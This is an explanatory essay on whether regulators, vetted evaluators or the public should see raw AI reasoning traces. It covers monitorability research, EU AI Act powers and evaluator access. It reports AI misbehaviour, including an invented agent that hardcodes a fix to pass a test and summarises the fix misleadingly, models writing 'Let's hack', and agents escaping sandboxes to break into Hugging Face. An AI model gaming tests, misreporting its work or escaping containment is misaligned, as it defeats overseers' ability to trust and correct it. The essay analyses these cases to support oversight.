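# Who should see raw AI reasoning traces: regulators, vetted evaluators or the public

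## What a reasoning trace is and who can read one

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate steps before it gives an answer or takes an action. Researchers call this text the chain of thought, or the reasoning trace. It can run from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. Developers train models to produce it because it improves the models' performance on mathematics, programming and other multi-step tasks. The trace is also useful for safety, because a monitor, which can be a person or an automated system, can read it for signs that the model is cheating, deceiving its user or following instructions planted by an attacker.

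Most leading developers keep the raw trace, the text exactly as the model produced it, private. Customers get a reasoning summary, a shorter text usually written by another model, or only the answer. So when a developer says that monitors can still read its model's reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, people outside the company mostly can't check the claim. The question is whether regulators, outside evaluators or the public should see more than customers do, and in what form.

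### How a trace comes about

A language model generates text one token at a time and computes each token from all the text before it. A reasoning model is also trained by reinforcement learning, in which it attempts many problems, a scoring system grades its final answers, and training strengthens whatever led to high grades. The grade normally doesn't depend on the trace. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) points out that a trace may therefore contain things that training would penalise in an answer, such as a plan to cheat.

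Korbak and colleagues argue that a model may have to write its plan down because of the Transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models. While a Transformer computes one token, information moves up through a fixed stack of layers and cannot come back down. To use a late layer's result in further computation, the model has to write a token and read it again. A long enough chain of dependent steps must therefore pass through the written text, which serves as working memory. People can usually follow this text because models learn from human writing to use words in roughly their ordinary senses.

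On easier tasks, a model often writes out its reasoning even though it doesn't need to, but later training could remove this tendency. Korbak and colleagues concede that even on hard tasks, the trace could contain the harmless part of the reasoning while the incriminating part stays in the activations, the numerical states inside the network.

An invented example shows what a reader learns from each kind of text. A user asks a coding agent to fix `days_between`, a function that fails its only test. The function should return 2 for 28 February to 1 March 2024, but it returns 1. The agent adds a table of "calendar corrections" to the code, with a single entry for 2024, and the test passes.

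| Raw trace | Reasoning summary | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Test wants 2, function gives 1. Leap day missing. Wait, are the dates in the wrong order? No, order is fine. The leap-year rule sits in a shared helper and billing uses that too. The test only covers 2024. If I add 2024 to a corrections table it passes. 2028 will still be wrong but nothing checks it. Call it a calendar correction. | I traced the failure to a missing leap day. I weighed changing a shared helper against a smaller change, and added a calendar correction so as not to disturb other code. | Fixed. `days_between` now counts the leap day correctly, and the test passes. |

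Someone who reviews only the code change sees a table with one entry, which could be real calendar data. The final answer is wrong for every other leap year. The summary contains nothing false, but it omits the sentence about 2028, the only one that matters. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) warns that a summary can drop the hedging, backtracking and self-correction that a monitor needs, and can make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. The paper argues this without measuring it, since its experiments used only raw traces and internal states.

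Real traces can be just as blunt. Korbak and colleagues cite models that wrote "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in their scoring, or noted that they were transferring money because a website had told them to. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) compared monitors that read traces with monitors that saw only actions and final outputs, using 13 evaluations in 24 test environments. The monitors that read traces did substantially better in almost every setting. But monitorability was very low on Scruples, a task about models telling users what they want to hear.

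OpenAI also asked its models follow-up questions, such as whether they had done "something sketchy". Monitors improved less when they saw only the new reply than when they also saw the new trace, so the traces held information that the replies left out. OpenAI ran these tests largely on its own models, and it cautions that they may not predict how well monitors would catch misbehaviour in real use.

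### Monitorability and faithfulness

Monitorability is how well a monitor can detect a given kind of behaviour from a model's trace and actions. It depends on both the monitor and the model, because a more capable monitor detects more from the same text and some models write text that is harder to interpret. Li and colleagues also require the monitor to beat a simple baseline on cases that were not used to develop it. A claim that a model is monitorable is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the behaviour and the monitor.

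Faithfulness is how far a trace reflects the factors and computation that produced the output. Nobody can determine this by reading the trace alone. To call a single reasoning step faithful, Li and colleagues require evidence that the model's activations encode the step's content and that this encoding helps cause the answer.

In the `days_between` task, a trace's faithfulness can differ from its usefulness to a monitor. If the model would have taken the shortcut whether or not billing used the shared helper, the trace gives a false reason and is unfaithful in that respect, but a monitor still catches the shortcut from the remark about 2028. Now suppose that the model attempts a general repair, and that the trace faithfully records every step of the computation, including a wrong rule that makes 2100 a leap year. If the monitor lacks the correct rule for century years, it cannot use the trace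 to detect the error and approves the work.

Li and colleagues looked for the same separation in real models. In one study, DeepSeek-14B, a fairly small model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, analysed code for security flaws. The researchers found a direction in its activations that was associated with the written step "identifies a vulnerability", then suppressed the variation along it. The model's verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they suppressed random directions. This is modest evidence (p = 0.051) that what the trace describes has some bearing on the answer.

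Monitoring still failed. A jury of three OpenAI models received the code, the trace, the model's answer and the correct reference answer, and graded each analysis as correct, partially correct or incorrect. Its grades matched the human grades 42 percent of the time, whereas grading every analysis as correct would have matched 53 percent of the time. Across DeepSeek-14B and two larger models, the jury identified only 4 of the 34 incorrect analyses. In one that it unanimously accepted, DeepSeek-14B attributed a memory overflow to null characters inside a string. The overflow could not have happened that way, because the three C functions involved all stop at the same null character. A human expert with the same materials agreed with the original human grades much more closely than the jury did, which suggests that the weakness was in the monitor.

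The other study took 398 exam questions and added to each a false statement that an expert favoured a wrong option. DeepSeek-14B chose that option 112 times, including on 48 questions it had answered correctly without the statement. A GPT-5.4 monitor sorted 22 cases into changed and unchanged answers without a mistake, but a rule based only on the final answer did equally well, so the monitor did not need the trace. Seven attempts to locate the effect in a small part of the model failed. Of the traces examined, 73 percent mention the expert, but it is unknown whether they accurately describe the expert's influence.

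Neither study produced a trace that anyone can certify as faithful or unfaithful, and the samples are small. They support Li and colleagues' narrower conclusion that evidence of monitorability is not evidence of faithfulness, or the reverse. A developer that publishes a good monitoring score has not shown that its traces are faithful, and one that only lets people read its traces has shown neither property. The paper proposes that every claim about these properties should state which property it concerns, what text or data the researchers examined, and which links from model to trace to output to monitor they tested or assumed.

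### What there is to disclose

"Sharing the traces" can mean several quite different disclosures.

Evaluation transcripts record a model's inputs, reasoning, actions and outputs during a test. They normally contain no real user's data, and the tester often knows what the model did, so a reader can check a monitor's verdict against the facts. Their weakness is that models sometimes recognise a test and behave differently, and the trace is one place this shows.

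A developer's internal agents are the models its own staff use for programming and research. Their traces cover real work on valuable systems, where a misbehaving model could do a lot of damage, and are full of proprietary code.

Training transcripts record the model's attempts during reinforcement learning. A reader could see a habit of cheating develop or the style of the trace change. OpenAI tracked monitorability across two of its own training runs and found no material decline. An outsider with only the finished model could not repeat that check. The transcripts would also reveal the developer's training tasks and much about how it scores the model's attempts.

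Deployment logs are the most direct evidence of what a model does in real use, but they are also the hardest to share because they may contain personal or business information.

A developer can compute aggregate scores from any of these records, such as the share of staged misbehaviour that a monitor caught. The scores expose no text, so readers cannot recompute them. Korbak and colleagues want developers to publish monitorability scores, with methods and limitations, in system cards. These are public documents in which developers report a model's tests, risks and safeguards.

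### How the traces went out of sight

The practice of hiding reasoning traces began with OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview. *Learning to reason with LLMs*, OpenAI's announcement of 12 September 2024, explained the decision under the heading "Hiding the Chains of Thought". OpenAI argued that a readable trace might one day let it detect a model manipulating its user, but only if the trace was not trained to comply with policy or please users, because such training could change what the model writes. An untrained trace may contain objectionable material, which OpenAI did not want to show users. The company also cited user experience and competitive advantage. It acknowledged that the decision had disadvantages, offered a model-written summary instead, and published a few raw examples with the announcement.

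These reasons do not apply equally to every reader. The worry about objectionable text is a reason to keep raw traces from ordinary users, but a weak reason to keep them from regulators or professional evaluators. Protecting a competitive advantage is a reason to withhold them from anyone who might pass them on.

DeepSeek took the opposite course in January 2025 when it released its R1 model with open weights, so anyone could download the trained parameters and run the model. Its chat service also displayed the trace as the model wrote it. For a few months other companies were fairly open too. Anthropic's *Extended thinking*, the documentation for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, described blocks in which the model "outputs its internal reasoning", and OpenAI's 2025 evaluation listed that model among those giving access to the full chain of thought. Google's developer tool displayed raw thoughts from early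 Gemini reasoning models. In May 2025 Google replaced the raw thoughts with summaries, and Anthropic did the same with its Claude 4 models.

### What customers see in late 2026

Second-hand accounts differ on whether Anthropic provides raw reasoning traces, probably because the company's programming interface returns a summary in a field named "thinking". Anthropic's *Thinking*, the current documentation, states that no setting returns the raw chain of thought. On most newer Claude models, the field is empty unless the customer asks for the summary.

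OpenAI's developer documentation likewise rules out access to raw reasoning but offers summaries on request. In its sample output, the model answers a question about the capital of France in one sentence, and the summary reports that it had considered adding a hint of the city's charm. A customer cannot check that summary against the raw text. Google's *Gemini thinking* describes its summaries as condensed versions of the model's raw thoughts, and a more recent Japanese edition, Google's *Gemini の思考*, confirms that only the final output is returned by default.

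All three companies do send customers the reasoning in encrypted form. A model needs its earlier reasoning to continue a long conversation, so the customer's software can store the encrypted text and return it with the next request. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that users could get Claude to decrypt and print this text by editing the earlier conversation, and that the company now blocks such edits on its newest models to hinder distillation (training one model on another's outputs to copy its abilities). Customers pay the full rate for the hidden tokens.

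The developer of an open-weight model cannot withhold the reasoning trace, because whoever runs the model generates the trace on a machine they control. This is true even of OpenAI's open-weight model, gpt-oss. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* tells programmers where the raw trace appears in the model's output. Li and colleagues could run their experiments because DeepSeek's models and Alibaba's QwQ-32B have open weights.

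| Provider and models | Raw trace | Summary | Also returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, hosted models up to GPT-6.2 Astra | No | On request; some customers must first verify their organisation | Encrypted reasoning, number of reasoning tokens |
| Anthropic, Claude models up to Fable 5.2 | No | On request; by default on Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and earlier | Encrypted copy of the full reasoning |
| Google, Gemini models up to 3.8 Flash | No | On request | Encrypted reasoning state, number of thought tokens |
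| OpenAI, gpt-oss (open weights) | Yes, in a separate "analysis" channel | Not needed | Everything the model generates |
| DeepSeek R1, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, Alibaba's QwQ-32B (open weights) | Yes, for anyone who runs the model | Not needed | Everything the model generates |

The last two rows describe the downloadable models. A company that hosts one can still hide the trace from its customers.

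### Four channels

A developer that withholds raw traces from customers could still share the evidence in four ways. One is to share it with public authorities such as the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises general-purpose AI models under the EU AI Act.

| Channel | Who reads | What they read | What they may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential disclosure to a regulator | Officials, such as the AI Office's staff | The developer's safety report, and traces or transcripts that the officials obtain | Decisions and general conclusions, without trade secrets |
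| Access for vetted evaluators | Outside organisations that accept terms of security and confidentiality, some with staff inside the developer | Raw traces from tests and, if the terms allow, from internal agents or training | Their own findings, once the developer has removed agreed confidential material |
| Public release of raw traces | Anyone | The full text, for all of a model's outputs or for a chosen set of evaluation transcripts | Quotations, criticism and fresh analyses of the same text |
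| Public summaries and scores | Anyone | Reasoning summaries, system cards and aggregate scores | Comment on the released material, without access to the traces behind it |

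## The case for confidential disclosure to a regulator

A regulator can demand a reasoning trace that a developer would rather not show, whereas the other three channels depend on the developer's agreement. In the EU, the European Commission, which includes the AI Office, has this power. The Commission can also fine a developer or order a model off the market, so it can act on its findings even if the developer disagrees.

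The Commission also receives reports from several competing developers, who would not share them with one another. Suppose one company's new model starts to reason in a private shorthand that monitors can't follow. An official who has seen readable traces from three equally capable rivals would know that a model of that ability can reason legibly, even if the company believes the shorthand is unavoidable.

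Confidentiality removes much of the commercial objection, because the Commission sells no models and EU law obliges its staff to protect trade secrets.

Until August 2026 the European Commission had to rely on AI companies to give it access voluntarily. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that by May, OpenAI had offered access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model, while four or five meetings with Anthropic about Claude Mythos Preview had produced none. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body with no regulation to enforce, had already tested Mythos.

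### What signatories send to the AI Office

The EU AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, which are roughly the most capable models on the EU market. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* sets out one way to meet those duties. The Commission appointed Samwald, Bengio and other independent experts to lead the drafting of its Safety and Security chapter, and published the Code in July 2025.

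Signing is voluntary. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories and names Meta as the most prominent non-signatory. Non-signatories have the same legal duties but must show in another way that they meet them. Under the Commission's guidelines, they should expect more requests for information and should answer in more detail.

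| What a signatory provides | When | What it can reveal about traces |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and Security Framework, unredacted | Within five business days of its approval | The developer's general method for assessing risk |
| Model Report | By the model's launch, or up to 15 business days later if the AI Office accepts the developer's good faith | Samples from tests, and any loss of legibility |
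| Updated Model Report | Within five business days of its approval; at least every six months for the most capable models, with some exceptions | Changes since the last report |
| Detailed description of architecture, evaluations and safeguards | On request | Whether the model still needs to write its reasoning down |
| Initial report of a serious incident | Two to 15 days after the developer learns of its model's involvement, depending on the harm | What material exists on the model's part in the incident |

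The Model Report is the most useful of these documents. The developer must deliver it unredacted, so the developer cannot black out a passage just because a rival would find it valuable. Samwald and colleagues allow one exception, for redactions that national security laws require. Most of the signatories Christoph names are American, so the US government largely determines how broad that exception is.

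The report must include all evaluation results relevant to understanding the model's systemic risks, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. If a particular trajectory materially affects the understanding of a risk, the developer must provide that as well. Five samples will usually miss a rare behaviour. The AI Office can ask for a larger random sample, but the developer still draws it.

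The samples can also arrive late. A developer that uses the 15-day extension must send an interim report without delay, but that report only has to justify the release and describe material changes in the risks. So a model could be on sale for three weeks before any official sees a test transcript.

Loss of legibility should reach the AI Office sooner, because it belongs to the part of the report on material changes. Samwald and colleagues give "if the model's chain-of-thought is less legible by humans" as an example of information relevant to whether safeguards work. They set no scale or threshold, so each developer decides how hard to read its traces must become before it reports the change.

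A developer that counts trace monitoring among its safeguards has to explain how it works, how well it withstands attack and where it fails. Samwald and colleagues give the example of a possible limitation in which training on examples of bad behaviour makes future instances harder to identify. The report also describes the training method in general terms. Officials who read both parts could ask whether any reward in training depended on the content of the trace.

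The details of the architecture matter because they affect whether a model needs its written trace. Korbak and colleagues argue that a Transformer has to use written text as its working memory. A new design that could pass results back internally might keep producing a readable trace it no longer needed, and someone who read only the traces could miss the change. The Model Report describes the architecture and the developer's plans for the next six months at a high level, and officials can request the full description if either looks significant.

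### Whether a hidden trace counts as an output

It is unclear whether the five samples must include hidden reasoning. Samwald and colleagues describe them as inputs and outputs "such as completions, generations, and/or trajectories", but their glossary defines neither "output" nor "trajectory".

The difference would matter in the invented `days_between` case, where only the trace shows that the agent knew its fix would fail in 2028.

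Several points favour including the trace. AI researchers commonly use "trajectory" for the whole record of an agent's steps, including its reasoning. The glossary refers to "trajectories and other outputs", which makes a trajectory a kind of output. The samples are meant to let officials interpret the results independently, and signatories have agreed to read the Code in light of its purpose.

However, the drafters named chains of thought when they wanted them. The rules on access for outside evaluators mention them, and a list of what evaluation teams may need includes them separately from "raw model outputs". The words "and/or" also suggest that completions alone might be enough.

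Reading "output" to include reasoning traces fits the purpose better, since an official can hardly interpret a result independently without seeing evidence that the developer used. But a developer that sent only answers and actions could reasonably argue that it had complied. The AI Office could settle the question by issuing guidance, or avoid it by using its legal powers, which do not depend on the meaning of "output".

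### The power to demand more

Article 91 allows the European Commission to require a developer's compliance documents and any additional information it needs to assess compliance. The request must state its purpose, its legal basis and a deadline. Article 101 allows fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for ignoring a request or answering it with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. These powers apply whether or not the developer has signed the Code.

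A regulator could most easily justify requesting traces when the developer relies on them to show that its model is safe. If a company tells the AI Office that its model is acceptably safe because a monitor checks the reasoning, officials would struggle to assess that claim without seeing some of the reasoning. A company that relies on other safeguards could argue that officials don't need its traces.

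If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself. The European Commission's text of *Article 92* also allows it to do so to investigate systemic risks across the EU, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the office. The Commission may appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation and demand access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code.

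The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows for access to a model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts it and the system's state while it runs, which officials may inspect and modify. This access may match or exceed that of the developer's own employees. The regulation doesn't mention reasoning traces, but if a company's engineers can read them, the Commission can ask for the same access. It can also require the developer to stop logging the Commission's access, so that the company can't study the official tests.

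This gives officials much stronger access than the Model Report does. They can run the model on their own tasks and generate new traces, so they don't depend on the developer's choice of tests. They can't recreate the model's training transcripts this way and would have to request them.

Christoph explains that the Commission can then require a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. In urgent cases, the July regulation lets the Commission keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings, if there appears to be an infringement and a risk of serious damage.

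### The first four months of enforcement

The European Commission's investigatory powers under the EU AI Act took effect on 2 August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* divides them into two sets. One concerned security, outside evaluations and monitoring models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Neither account mentions reasoning traces.

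By then the Commission had more pressing incidents to consider. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes how an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, to look for test answers. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three Claude models had breached real organisations during cybersecurity tests, because a configuration error had left supposedly isolated environments connected to the internet.

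In early November the Commission sent both companies further questions about which models were involved, how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, confirmed to reporters in Lisbon that the companies had reported incidents as the Act requires. But the Commission had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing.

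Raw traces could help with an inquiry like this. A log of actions shows that an agent entered another company's server, but the trace may show whether the agent thought the server was part of the test. Signatories' final incident reports must describe the outputs that led to the harm, so the uncertainty over the word "output" applies here too.

In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" so far. By that account, it had not yet used its power to evaluate either company's models in response to the incidents.

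The reach of these powers is disputed. Some lawyers maintain that the Act covers only models already on the market. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official who accepted that the rules do not apply during testing, but argued that they do once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. On either view, an agent that deceives its developer but never leaves the laboratory may fall outside the Act. Signatories have promised to assess risks throughout development, which covers part of this gap, but only for those companies.

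### What US states collect in confidence

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers some of this internal use. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, normally every three months. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The state's public records law exempts both the summaries and the incident reports.

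SB 53 requires developers to report when a model deceives them to subvert controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A developer might well discover such behaviour in a trace. But the report only has to give the date, why the event qualifies, a short plain statement of what happened and whether internal use was involved. SB 53 gives the Office of Emergency Services no power like the one in Article 91 to demand the underlying text.

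New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, shortens the deadline for reporting a critical safety incident to 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois has gone further on checking with SB 315, which Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. An auditor could have good reason to read traces. State officials, however, mostly receive developers' accounts of their evidence, and a developer can write an incident report or risk summary without including any reasoning traces.

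### Whether officials could use what they receive

The AI Office may be too small for the job. In June 2026, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. In a statement included in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Code's chairs and vice-chairs called for 100 people in the safety unit alone and 200 to implement the Act as a whole. They also wanted faster recruitment and better pay for technical staff.

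In an invented but plausible case, a Model Report covers 40 evaluations and each trace runs to 20,000 tokens, or about 15,000 words. The minimum of five samples from each evaluation makes 200 transcripts, or three million words. One official reading 250 words a minute would need 200 hours, or five working weeks, to read the transcripts for a single model.

Automated monitors could save officials time by picking out the suspicious transcripts. Officials would still need to read some of the others, because Li and colleagues' jury of AI models missed most of the errors it was shown.

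The European Commission can get outside help from a scientific panel, which has 60 independent experts according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. It is also building its own secure test environments, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). But few experts know the latest models well, and many of them have worked for the developers. When the Commission judges an expert's independence, it must consider contracts with any developer over at least the previous 12 months. This rule guards against conflicts of interest but further reduces the number of eligible experts.

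A second worry is capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it supervises. The AI Office depends on developers for technical explanations and competes with them for staff. A friendly relationship could also influence its discretionary decisions, such as whether to accept that a late Model Report was delayed in good faith. Governments can apply pressure too. Bloomberg notes that President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American firms.

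People other than the regulator's officials can also bring problems to light. The scientific panel can ask the Commission to demand information from a developer and can issue alerts that lead to an evaluation. According to Help Net Security, a developer's employees and contractors can report anonymously through a whistleblower tool, and companies that build on its models can file complaints. An engineer who knew that the submitted traces were unrepresentative could use the tool to say so. These routes can reveal that a regulator has been misled, but they cannot force it to act if it is reluctant.

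Leaks are a more concrete danger, because a store of traces from every leading developer would be an obvious target for spies and rivals. In May, according to The Decoder, a European Commission spokesperson gave no specifics when a reporter asked how the Commission would secure access to a model. Article 78 of the Act requires authorities to request only the data they strictly need, protect it with adequate cybersecurity and delete it when they no longer need it. *Recital 167* extends the duty of confidentiality to everyone involved in applying the Act. Officials could reduce the danger further by reading traces on the developer's systems and keeping copies only of those that support a finding.

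A developer's right of defence could also expose its competitors' traces. If the European Commission brings a case against one developer, that company's outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read every document in the file in full, under terms of disclosure that forbid them to pass anything on. The Commission's regulation lets it withhold or redact documents in exceptional circumstances, and the company's own staff see only redacted versions. The file could include a competitor's traces that the Commission had used for comparison, so this risk comes from one of the main advantages of disclosure to a regulator, which is that it can compare developers.

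The hardest objection to answer is that the public cannot judge the regulator's work. Officials might study a developer's traces carefully and find them readable, or they might never open the files, and outsiders would hear nothing in either case. The Court of Justice can review a fine, but there is no fine to review when officials decide that nothing is wrong. The developer's published summary of its Model Report may leave out sensitive commercial information.

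Trade-secret claims can make the Act harder to enforce (Oxford Law Blogs, 2025). But in formal proceedings, the Commission can require a company to justify each confidentiality claim, document by document, and may treat the information as non-confidential if the company does not. It can also disclose confidential material if there is an overriding interest in disclosure, after giving the company a week to object.

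The AI Office could answer part of the objection without publishing any traces. Each year, it could report how many it had requested from each developer, how many its staff had read and how often they disagreed with the developer's monitor. These figures would show whether officials were reading the traces, while revealing little that a rival could use. The public would still have to trust the officials' judgement of what they read.

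## The case for giving raw traces to vetted outside evaluators

The AI Office publishes little of what it learns, whereas outside evaluators usually intend to publish their findings. A vetted evaluator can read raw traces, keep them secret and still tell the public whether the traces support the developer's claims.

Evaluators also have skills that a regulator would struggle to hire. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that specialises in testing advanced models, lists two three-week exercises from 2026 in which its staff stress-tested the systems that monitor internal agents at Anthropic and OpenAI.

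An evaluator can test what a trace suggests. In the invented `days_between` case, an evaluator who read the remark about 2028 could give the agent the same task with a test for 2028 added, or with the billing system removed, and run each version 100 times. The evaluator could then tell the public that the agent knowingly submitted a faulty repair in, say, 30 of 100 runs, without quoting any of its reasoning.

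Evaluators have already vouched for evidence that the public couldn't see. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic gave METR an unredacted version of its report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR then published its opinion of the evidence and of the passages Anthropic removed from the public version.

### What the EU Code asks for

The EU Code of Practice calls for signatories to use outside evaluators before and after a model's release. Unlike the rules on Model Report samples, the rules on outside evaluators explicitly mention chains of thought.

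Under Appendix 3.5, independent evaluators as well as the developer's own staff should test a model for systemic risk before release. A developer can skip the outside testing if the model is at least as safe as one that has already passed an assessment, or if the developer searched early and found no qualified evaluators. In the second case, it must allow for the added uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. To qualify, evaluators need expertise in the risk and in testing models, adequate information security, and an agreement to protect any commercial secrets they see.

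Appendix 3.4 sets out what both internal and external evaluation teams should have. It suggests qualifications such as a doctorate or equivalent experience, a widely used evaluation method of their own, or three years' work in a relevant field. Teams should get access to the model's chains of thought and internal states "as appropriate", and information about its training and earlier test results. They should also have enough time, at least 20 business days for most evaluations. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less.

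Measure 3.5 applies once the model is on the market. Signatories promise an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version, the version with the fewest safeguards, and the chains of thought of both, if available. A developer that has traces but hides them from customers could hardly call them unavailable. Signatories must also publish their criteria for selecting evaluators, and they may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules for testing the model or publishing their findings.

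One of those rules is to follow the developer's procedure for disclosing vulnerabilities. That procedure may not delay publication more than 30 business days after the developer learns of the findings, unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary, for example because publication would materially increase the risk.

These are useful promises, but they leave the developer a lot of discretion. The Code doesn't say how many evaluators are adequate, and a developer may give fewer of them access to the traces than to the model. Measure 3.5 also doesn't cover models that a company uses only internally. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to sell.

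### Three levels of access

The Code allows "appropriate" to mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues try to define the word more precisely by matching each of these standards to a level of access.

| Level | Access to the model | Information from the developer | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, "best practice" | Queries and outputs, which can include raw traces | Minimal, such as the system prompt and a list of safeguards | A minor update, or a new model with low systemic risk |
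| AL2, "the state of the art" | Also fine-tuning, the probabilities the model assigns to each token, and a limited view of its internal states | Substantial, such as evaluation methods and accuracy figures for trace monitors | A large jump in capability |
| AL3, "more innovative" | Full access to internal states and training signals | Comprehensive, such as full evaluation reports and test transcripts | A step-change in capability, or a release that depends on the result |

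Raw traces belong to the lowest level of access because an evaluator can read them without examining the model's internals. Charnock and colleagues explain that traces help an evaluator tell whether a model failed a task because it couldn't do it or because it refused or held back. They are more worried about access to token probabilities, which an evaluator could use to work out details of the model's architecture.

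An evaluator at the lowest access level reads only the traces from its own tests. At AL2 it also learns how accurate the developer's trace monitor is, and at AL3 it also sees transcripts of the developer's own tests. Checking a company's claim about its monitor therefore requires much more than permission to read traces.

### From GPT-5 to the Hugging Face incident

In 2025 METR evaluated the reasoning version of GPT-5 with access to its traces. OpenAI also attested that METR's findings did not contradict its own internal results, according to Charnock and colleagues.

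OpenAI reviewed METR's report before publication. METR's Lucas Sato later listed what the report had left out, including some longer extracts from the reasoning traces, details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, and some context about an interim report. Sato said these omissions did not affect METR's conclusions or tone. The review seemed reasonable to him because, he said, the report was not intended as robust formal oversight. Readers could see short extracts from the traces but could not judge them in their longer context.

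Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw traces, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026. They also gave METR non-public information about how they used and monitored AI internally. The assessment covered 16 February to 16 March.

METR wanted to know whether a company's own agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but could not have made it very hard to shut down. The report's summary combines the traces with METR's tests and the companies' information, so readers can't tell how much the traces contributed.

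No company could veto the public report, but each could redact or anonymise its non-public information. METR noted only the redactions it considered highly relevant to the conclusions about risk. Companies could also leave the project silently before approving any non-public information for publication, so one with embarrassing traces could have left without the public learning that it had taken part.

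The investigation of the Hugging Face incident shows much more clearly what traces can add. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days at OpenAI over three visits in July and August. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. The three investigators examined about 1,300 transcripts with raw traces and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

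Wijk and colleagues found that most of the agents seemed to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked, not to look for test answers, as early accounts had said. The agents had already worked out how to produce the answers, but they believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify any answer obtained improperly. OpenAI had not used a scorer of that kind, so the agents could have cheated successfully without the attack.

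A log of the break-in would not have shown this mistaken belief. The traces also showed agents recognising that the attack was outside their assigned tasks and joining it anyway. The difference matters for preventing another incident because an agent that doesn't know the limits of its task needs a different remedy from one that knowingly ignores them.

The evaluators could also check how complete the evidence was. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the evaluators pointed out gaps, it provided 1,196 from a simpler and broader search, including some they had already seen. The evaluators then picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and looked for the transcript each came from. From this they estimated that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95 percent of the relevant message traffic.

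OpenAI still limited what the evaluators could do and publish. It had shut down the main research model, so they could not question it or run new tests on it. The agreed scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training and how well OpenAI's safeguards worked. The evaluators' private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 verbatim extracts from traces, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version. The evaluators paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases. They reported that, apart from the redactions they noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

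Thirty quotations and a set of marked paraphrases were enough to explain why the agents acted as they did. Readers cannot check whether the evaluators chose typical passages, but they can tell which words a model wrote and which a person wrote.

### The autumn 2026 agreements

Visiting investigators examined the Hugging Face incident, but in September Anthropic committed to placing evaluators inside the company. On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised outside evaluators "employee-like access".

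Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the first arrangement on 15 October. The company argued that it couldn't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious users or competitors. Instead, it would give evaluators deep access and have them share their evidence and conclusions. Six METR employees received company computers, office space and access to internal tools similar to that of Anthropic's own risk teams. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic staff may talk to them as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risk, except on a few subjects.

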